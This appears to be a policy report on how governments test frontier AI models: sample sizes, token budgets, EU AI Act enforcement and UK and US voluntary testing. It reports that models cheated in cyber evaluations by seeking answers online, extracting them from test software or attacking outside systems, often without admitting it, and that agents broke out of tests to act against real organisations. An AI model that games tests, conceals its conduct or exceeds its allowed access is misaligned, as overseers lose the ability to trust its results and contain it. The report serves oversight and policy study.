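Both real results are compatible with the same underlying success rate, say 45 per cent, which would mean the model did not improve. If the two versions were equally able and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The later checkpoint may well be better, but these counts do not establish it.

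With 50 attempts per version and unchanged success rates, the intervals would no longer overlap. A tester would need about 42 attempts per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

Extra attempts reduce only random error. If the testers had also changed the prompts, tools or computing budget between April and May, even 1,000 attempts would not separate the effect of those changes from an improvement in the model.

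The testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed. An attempt that stops at step 31 counts as a failure in the table, just like one that stops at step 2. The early version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But the steps differ in difficulty, so a regulator should not assume that a model that reaches step 16 is halfway to a successful attack.

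Ten attempts are enough for some legal purposes. If a duty applies to any model that can complete the attack at all, a single genuine success triggers it. Under the hypothetical 25 per cent limit, the later checkpoint is over the limit because its whole interval is above 25 per cent, while the early version could be on either side. A regulator that acts only when the whole interval is above the limit would restrict only the later checkpoint, and one that acts unless the whole interval is below the limit would restrict both. That choice decides whether the company or the public bears the risk of an uncertain test, so it should be written into the rule rather than left to the testers.

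### How the computing budget changes the result

The Last Ones also shows why a score means little unless the reader knows the budget. Testers usually measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop an attempt when the budget runs out. No model that AISI tested could finish the simulation on fewer than 30 million tokens. Under a lower cap, every model would have failed, and a regulator might have concluded that none of them could carry out the attack.

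In March 2026, AISI warned in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers needed large token budgets to see what recent models could do. It then tested models across a range of budgets, from low to high, for *More compute, more capability*. About 8 per cent of its shorter cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

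The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of cyber task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with a limit of 50 million. If a law restricted models with a horizon above three hours, whether it covered this model would depend on the token limit the tester chose.

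Larger token budgets also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra computing power. A regulator that stuck to an old budget to keep results comparable would increasingly underestimate new models.

More computing power does not improve results on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, in fields including medicine and cybersecurity. AISI reports that on the health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

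METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, concludes that a plain score is fine if spending more would hardly change it. If the score is still rising, the tester needs a measure that accounts for the spending. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against spending, and is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result for each kind of test.

Testing at high budgets is expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation that required five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to nearly 27 billion in all. It also reports that statistical estimates from 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. AISI's optstop software also saves money by continuing to test where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

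A regulator can narrow the question by deciding whose budget matters. A foreign intelligence service could easily spend an amount that a lone criminal may be unable to afford. However, computing power gets cheaper over time, so a limit based on what criminals can afford today needs regular review.

### Cheating in tests

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Some models looked for the answer online, while others tried to get it from the test software or attacked computers outside the exercise.

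For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had another language model read the full record of each run and flag forbidden actions. The testers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimum estimates.

Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 tried most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI concluded that the details of a model's training have a large influence on cheating.

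These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they do not mean that 14 per cent of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and knows of no case in which cheating inflated them, but it cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed. By contrast, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

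Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. A regulator should therefore ask for the record of what the model did and for evidence that a person has checked the successful runs.

AISI fears that faster releases will leave testers too little time for this checking. The tests also need protection. In one case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's test systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

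### What questions and answers can establish

Many outside testers have only black-box access, which means they can only send questions to a system and see its answers. This is often enough to show that a product did something wrong. If a shop's chatbot repeatedly quotes false prices, a consumer regulator can save the conversations as evidence without needing to know how the underlying model works. This evidence also comes from the product customers use.

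Black-box tests are much weaker evidence that something cannot happen than that it can. If a model fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 28 per cent by the Wilson method. After 100 failures the upper limit falls to about 4 per cent, but this limit applies only to the prompts and tools the testers tried.

In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute asked for deeper access to models, including versions without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune them, which means giving a model extra training on a narrow subject. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. The institute also asked for regular technical discussions with the developer and for the results of the developer's own tests, to check its findings against them.

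| Access | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Proof of what the system did in the test | Abilities hidden by filters or weak prompts |
| Safeguards switched off | A better measure of the model's own ability | Abilities that need further training to appear |
| The model's written reasoning | Some evidence of how it approached a task | Reasons that it never wrote down |
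| Fine-tuning | A test of what a determined user could bring out | What a more skilled or better-funded team could achieve |
| The model's internal workings | A chance to look for causes that its answers do not reveal | How to interpret what the testers find |
| Company records and staff | Evidence of what the company knew and did | Anything that nobody recorded or disclosed |

In the cheating study, AISI compared the models' actions with their written reasoning, but it had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning. It could count how often those two models tried to cheat, but not check whether they had considered the rules first.

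The main objection to deeper access is security. Each person or computer with access to an unreleased model creates another opportunity for theft, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. AISI acknowledges that testing may also produce a more dangerous model than the original, such as one with its safeguards removed and extra training in a harmful subject. AISI limits access to named groups of staff who need it and uses code names for companies and tests.

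The institute's own experience partly supports the objection. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described the security changes it had made since and said more work remained.

These risks justify controls on deeper access but are a weak reason to refuse it, because a developer can keep the model on its own computers and let testers switch off safeguards or fine-tune it through a restricted connection. A regulator without a legal right to such access has to negotiate for it, and should ask for as much as it needs to support its claim. A case about a chatbot's false prices may need only saved conversations, but a finding that a model cannot help someone make a weapon needs tests without safeguards and probably fine-tuning as well.

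### Secret questions and open methods

A test loses much of its value once the questions are public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. A model trained on them can score well without being any better at the tasks the test is meant to measure. Testers can put distinctive strings of text in their published data to help detect this, but they cannot keep the data out of training altogether. ISED also warns that developers can generate similar questions from the published ones. It concludes that testers have to withhold a large part of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

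Keeping the test questions secret within the institute can also hide mistakes, because nobody outside can find an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the marking scheme.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, contains 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, where the same knowledge could help a legitimate chemist or someone trying to cause harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, developed it with the American centre, which chose the subject. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

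Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, with the best reaching about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Contrary to Scale's expectations, the models did not refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

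Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it was essential that the models had never seen the data. Chance is a minor problem with 600 questions, since the 95 per cent interval around the best score runs only from about 63 to 71 per cent, but it is much harder to judge how dangerous a score of 67 per cent is. Scale's lead researcher said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model. Measuring that takes an experiment with people, like AISI's study of virus protocols, because a test that only questions models does not measure what novices do with the answers. AISI uses question-and-answer tests as a guide to where such studies are needed, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the tests alone.

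A regulator would also want to know whether Scale does business with any of the companies whose models it tested. ISED recommends that testers disclose such relationships with their results.

The Canadian institute handles the conflict between secrecy and openness by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public can learn how the testers built and checked the questions, and can see invented examples. Other governments and trusted evaluators can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer can receive the details of any weakness it needs to fix.

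This arrangement could also work in a legal case. A second institute could run the hidden questions and report whether it got the same result. The first institute could publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before receiving the model, which would prove that nobody had changed the questions to suit the result. Publishing part of the test would let anyone judge its quality, and a model that did much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones would probably have trained on the published ones.

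Hidden questions can still leak during the test. When testers use a closed model on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question they send, so AISI has asked companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. NIST has tried another approach. In July 2026 it opened a programme in which developers submit their models and NIST tests them on data the developers cannot see, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports. This requires developers to trust NIST with their models. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

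## Evaluation by legal order in the European Union

The AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the Office, has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, require changes and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The powers matter most for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce dangers such as help with chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control. An official evaluation can check whether they have done so.

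### From the provider's own tests to a fine

#### The provider's tests (Article 55)

The provider has to test first. According to the European Commission, the main duties of providers of models with systemic risk are to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 also requires the evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so a provider that still used the small token budgets of 2024 might break the rule in 2026, even if it tested every model.

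Most of the large providers have signed the EU's code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta has not signed and must show compliance by other means. Signatories send the Office a safety framework and a report on each model, so the Office usually has the provider's own account of the tests before it opens a case.

#### Alerts from the scientific panel (Article 90)

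A panel of independent experts can warn the Office about a model by issuing a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve for two years and may not work for an AI provider. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the new panel has the full 60 places. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

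An alert needs the support of a majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. Once the Office has all the information it needs, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any measure. It can close the alert without taking action.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of its members agree. The Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

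A case can begin without the panel. Employees can report a provider anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89(2). Ordinary users have a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), so they cannot use it to make a formal complaint about a chatbot's underlying model.

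#### Requests for information (Article 91)

The Commission can ask a provider for its technical documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to a legal note on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first.

These requests are for documents and written answers. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission could also interview company staff. According to the note on Mondaq, that power and the power to inspect premises come from Article 75a, which covers certain AI systems. The Office could therefore use that article to interview staff about a company's own chatbot, but Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews about the model alone.

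#### Evaluation (Article 92)

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office must therefore be able to explain why the documents did not answer its question. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Office can begin these investigations with testing, without first requesting documents.

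In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its approval. The Office may first discuss the provider's internal tests and safeguards in a structured dialogue.

#### Corrective measures and fines (Articles 93 and 101)

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the text adopted in 2024, it can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A test result therefore has a direct legal effect in the EU that it lacks in the United Kingdom and the United States. The provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

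The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover.

Some press reports give higher figures. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to 7 per cent, but that limit applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to the duties of model providers.

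To fine a provider, the Commission has to show intent or negligence. A lawyer told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same as for unsafe conduct, so a provider that expects a bad result cannot lower it by refusing the evaluation.

### What the Commission can demand

The Act mentions access through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to a model) and through other suitable means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It came into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

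#### Access to the model

The Commission's decision must specify the kind of access and the deadline. The Commission may request the model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It may also request every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the wording does not cap access at that level. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a case about a missing copyright policy would hardly justify demanding the weights.

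The decision can also set minimum speeds, which matter because testers who need 50 million tokens for each attempt could not finish over a slow connection.

The Commission can require the provider to turn off any logging of the tests, but only as far as is necessary to protect the tests' integrity and confidentiality. AISI has to ask companies to turn off logging.

The regulation does not expressly mention versions of a model without safeguards. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for them to be mentioned. If the provider's own staff use such a version, the Commission can ask for the same access. If none exists, the provider could argue that the regulation does not oblige it to make one.

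#### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests, which the March draft did not require. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment.

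A recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone, because the Commission only has to take it into account. Uuk compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years. He acknowledged that few people know how to test advanced models, and proposed letting experts come directly from AI companies until August 2028. A strict three-year rule would probably exclude many of the best testers today, but the Commission could at least publish its reasons whenever it appoints someone with a recent contract.

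The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation and does not require the Commission to publish the findings, though Uuk had asked for both rules. A customer may therefore never learn that the Office tested a model, or what it found.

#### Urgent measures and the right to reply

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, but it must order the measures before it formally opens proceedings. Uuk called this time limit arbitrary because a serious danger may come to light during the proceedings, but the Commission kept it.

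Before the Commission imposes a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the provider can normally read the evidence in full under a confidentiality agreement, while the provider's own staff see a version without other parties' secrets.

This largely deals with the problem of a test score that the defendant cannot check. Exceptions cover especially sensitive documents and internal papers of the Commission and the panel. If the Commission used one to withhold the test logs, the provider would have a good argument that it could not defend itself.

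The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a general limit of ten years.

### A case from alert to decision

Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion starts selling access to a model in the EU in January 2027. In February, two universities show that the model can break into small company networks when it has the right software tools. On 1 March, 34 of the panel's 60 members vote for an alert.

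The AI Office informs the Board and asks the provider for its test records. The records show no successful attacks in 50 attempts on the system that customers use, but the provider stopped every attempt after 2 million tokens. In a structured dialogue, the provider says that criminals would not spend more. The Office is not convinced, so it consults the Board and decides to run its own tests.

The Commission demands access to the model with and without safeguards and gives the provider ten working days. It also tells the provider to turn off logging. The provider objects to one of the experts because she worked for a rival eight months earlier, and the Commission replaces her.

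Without safeguards and with a limit of 50 million tokens, the model completes a simulated attack in 31 of 100 attempts. A tester then finds a rewording that gets past the filters, and the system on sale succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 20 per cent.

These successes raise a serious concern about a systemic risk, which allows the Commission to require better safeguards. They do not prove a breach, because Article 55 sets no maximum success rate, but they suggest that the provider's tests were too weak. To prove that the tests were too weak, the Commission relies on advice published in 2026 that testers need large budgets. It also relies on an internal message in which a manager refused to pay for longer tests, which is strong evidence of negligence.

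The Commission asks the provider to repair the filters and disconnect the model from the hacking tools until the Office has tested it again. If the provider promised to do both, the Commission could make the promise binding and take no further action. But the provider repairs the filters and leaves the tools connected, so the Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings.

The provider has 30 days to reply. Its outside experts read the logs and find that two of the 12 successes depended on a password the testers had left in the network by mistake. The Commission drops those two. The case still holds because ten successes remain and much of the evidence comes from the provider's own records.

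The Commission fines the provider €150 million, a quarter of the maximum, after considering how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The provider can ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce the fine.

### Models that are not on the market

This case would be harder if the provider had not yet released the model. The incidents that drew attention to the AI Office in 2026 happened during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

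The European Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) until the model is retired. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, a Commission spokesman also said that the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects its internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator on the Act, say that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

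Much of the legal text supports the lawmakers' position. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", so the Act covers such testing. But the Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that unexpectedly breaks out of a simulated network does not fit this definition well. The 2024 text also contains no reference to a loss of control that affects the internal market, the condition the spokesman gave.

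The Commission has two good arguments. Providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and this duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Regulation 2026/1755 also lets the Commission keep a model off the market because of an apparent breach, which implies that a provider can break the rules before release. The second argument is weaker, because the Commission adopted that regulation to implement the Act and cannot use it to extend the Act's scope.

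| Where is the model? | Can the Office order an evaluation? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | Yes, and it can examine the provider's tests from before the release | The Act clearly covers the model |
| In testing, but developed from a model already on the EU market | Probably | The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat versions from the same large pre-training run as one model |
| In testing, with no version on the EU market | Doubtful | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) point against it, and the duty to notify points in favour |
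| In use only inside the company | Usually not | Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses, within limits |

The limits in the last row could be important. Recital 97, which explains the Act but is not binding by itself, exempts a company's internal use of its own model only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The exemption may not apply to an unreleased model that engineers depend on to run an online service.

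Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts had reached no clear consensus on how the Act applies to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, which relies on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Until the EU courts decide the question, a provider could refuse access to an unreleased model and have a reasonable chance of winning in court. Victims of an attack may still have claims under other laws, such as data protection law.

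### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

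One set of questions covered how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent outside evaluations, and how they monitor models on the market. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law.

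The Office made the requests as a first step and did not accuse anyone of a breach. The safety questions could still lead to an evaluation, because the Office needs to know what a provider has tested before it can find the answers insufficient.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission had not named any companies until then, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already given the Commission documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered the documents insufficient.

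In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November still described the Commission as gathering information, and campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

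### Staffing, and how soon to use the powers

The Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. By October, The New Indian Express put the total staff at around 125.

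The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. The increase depends on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP reported it as settled. If every new post went to the safety and compliance teams, they would grow from 72 to 110.

The hypothetical case needed 200 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, or as many as 10 billion tokens in total, and people had to check the successful attempts by hand. Outside experts could do part of this work, but the Office's staff would still have to write the access decision, supervise the tests and defend the result in court. The present teams probably could not manage several cases of this size at once.

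American law could also restrict the EU's access to models. The EU had tried for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, and The New Indian Express links the delay to US export control orders. An EU official admitted that the problem could return. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse access, but an American company would still be bound by an order from its own government.

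The Commission prefers to begin with informal talks. On its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Talks take less staff time than a formal case and can lead to a fix within days. They may also encourage companies to be open, since a company that expected an immediate fine might wait for its lawyers' advice before saying anything. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before these became public.

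Enforcement also carries a political risk, since President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google under another law in July. If the Commission lost its first AI case because it had chosen a model outside the Act's scope, it would have risked tariffs for nothing, and other providers would be more willing to refuse its demands.

Those who want early enforcement doubt that talks will be enough. Touzet said that the first three to six months would probably shape the following years, and that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a disaster. Campaigners also point out that the Office relies heavily on providers' accounts of their own tests. The Commission has said that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May that the Act required it to report, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure.

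Delay also reduces the value of an evaluation, because companies replace their models quickly. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted that a provider can respond to an investigation by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another. The Commission could still fine the provider for the old model, but ordering it to fix that model would no longer protect anyone.

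Starting with talks makes sense when a provider answers fully and fixes faults quickly. The case for talks is much weaker once the Office has found a provider's answers insufficient, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office could then evaluate one model already on the EU market, where its legal power is clear, for a single risk such as cyber-attacks. It would not have to impose a fine, and even a small evaluation would show whether it can get the access it is legally entitled to.

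## Evaluation by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

Neither AISI nor the American centre can make a developer hand over a model for testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute covering access to models before and after public release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as non-binding. AISI's arrangements are also voluntary, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change that.

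A developer that agrees to a test still controls much of it. It can decide when to hand over the model, which version to provide and how much to explain about the safeguards. It also decides what to do about the results. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models. However, each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its systems meet it.

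Companies have reasons to take part. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A developer cannot easily hire a private firm to check its model against secret information about weapons. But according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes use different tests. If the results differ, a company has a reason to dispute the less favourable one.

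### Where the results go

#### Private reports and repairs

The most direct way to use a result is to report it privately to the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, say that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. That figure does not show how many the companies fixed.

Developers sometimes publish these findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. This is good evidence that AISI's work reaches the engineers, but weaker evidence that the American centre found nothing, because companies choose what to publish and the centre can do some of its testing in classified environments.

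#### Security agencies and ministers

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI uses its findings in daily contact with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. AISI has also published work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced models. The public can't judge how useful AISI's confidential briefings are, because neither the advice nor the response to it is normally published.

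Liz Kendall, then business secretary, wrote an open letter to British business leaders in April 2026, after AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos. She quoted AISI's conclusion that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she urged boards to discuss cyber risks regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance.

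A test can influence people without any legal power behind it, but that influence has limits. Kendall could use the letter to warn the businesses that criminals might attack, but AISI's result did not allow her to require Anthropic to do anything.

#### Published findings and guidance

AISI can also publish its findings. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. OpenAI had already released Astra, so customers could use the finding to decide how to supervise the model but could not have asked OpenAI to fix the model before release.

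On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a paper on the problems facing the most advanced developers and the technical practices they need most urgently. It also explains how AISI will develop those practices with industry and others. AISI does not seek to mandate requirements.

Such advice can still acquire legal force elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, and the AI Office could cite AISI's guidance as evidence of what that is. A British court hearing a negligence claim might similarly use the guidance to decide what a careful developer would have done.

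In October the American centre also published guidance with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, setting out ten voluntary practices. They cover incidents in which an AI agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or testing, and advise developers to confirm that they have contained the agent before letting it resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

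### British regulators that can inspect systems in use

Several British regulators have the legal powers that AISI lacks, each within its own field. The table covers four, whose powers come mainly from the Data Protection Act 2018, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the rules on medical devices and the Online Safety Act 2023.

| Field | Regulator | How can it examine an AI system? | Whom can it examine? |
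|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Information Commissioner | By entering premises, inspecting equipment and watching how an organisation processes personal data | Organisations that handle personal data, which can include a model's developer |
| Finance | Financial Conduct Authority | By demanding documents and requiring a firm to obtain a report from an independent expert | Banks, insurers and other authorised firms |
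| Medicines and medical devices | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | By inspecting manufacturers and their technical documents | Makers of software intended for medical uses such as diagnosis |
| Communications | Ofcom | By demanding information, having a company demonstrate how its algorithms work, and carrying out audits | Online services that the Online Safety Act covers |

If a bank's chatbot gave customers wrong advice about their mortgages, the Financial Conduct Authority could require the bank to pay an independent expert to examine the chatbot. The expert would see the best evidence of what went wrong: the instructions the bank wrote, the records of conversations and the complaints. Examining the underlying model would be much harder for the authority if the bank rented it from a company in California that the authority does not regulate.

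The powers also leave gaps between fields. Software sold for reading X-rays has to meet the medical device rules, but a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms may not count as a medical device, since its maker did not intend it for that purpose. The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time could fall outside it.

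AISI could help these regulators a great deal by telling them what to try first when they inspect a product. If it has found that users can bypass a model's safeguards with a few simple phrases, for example, a regulator could try those phrases on products built on that model. The government's factsheet does not name sector regulators among those who receive AISI's findings from day to day. Transformer says that AISI feeds into regulatory regimes, and Raconteur predicted that the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Health Service would soon update their guidance in light of AISI's tests. Neither documents a case in which an AISI finding led a regulator to inspect a system or change a rule.

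The Commons committee's proposals would create that link by law. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and stop a company from releasing a model. AISI would remain separate from the regulator.

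### How AISI lost and regained access in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and offered it only to approved partners. AISI did not get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

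The government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, only the week before. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller answer in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and trade committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

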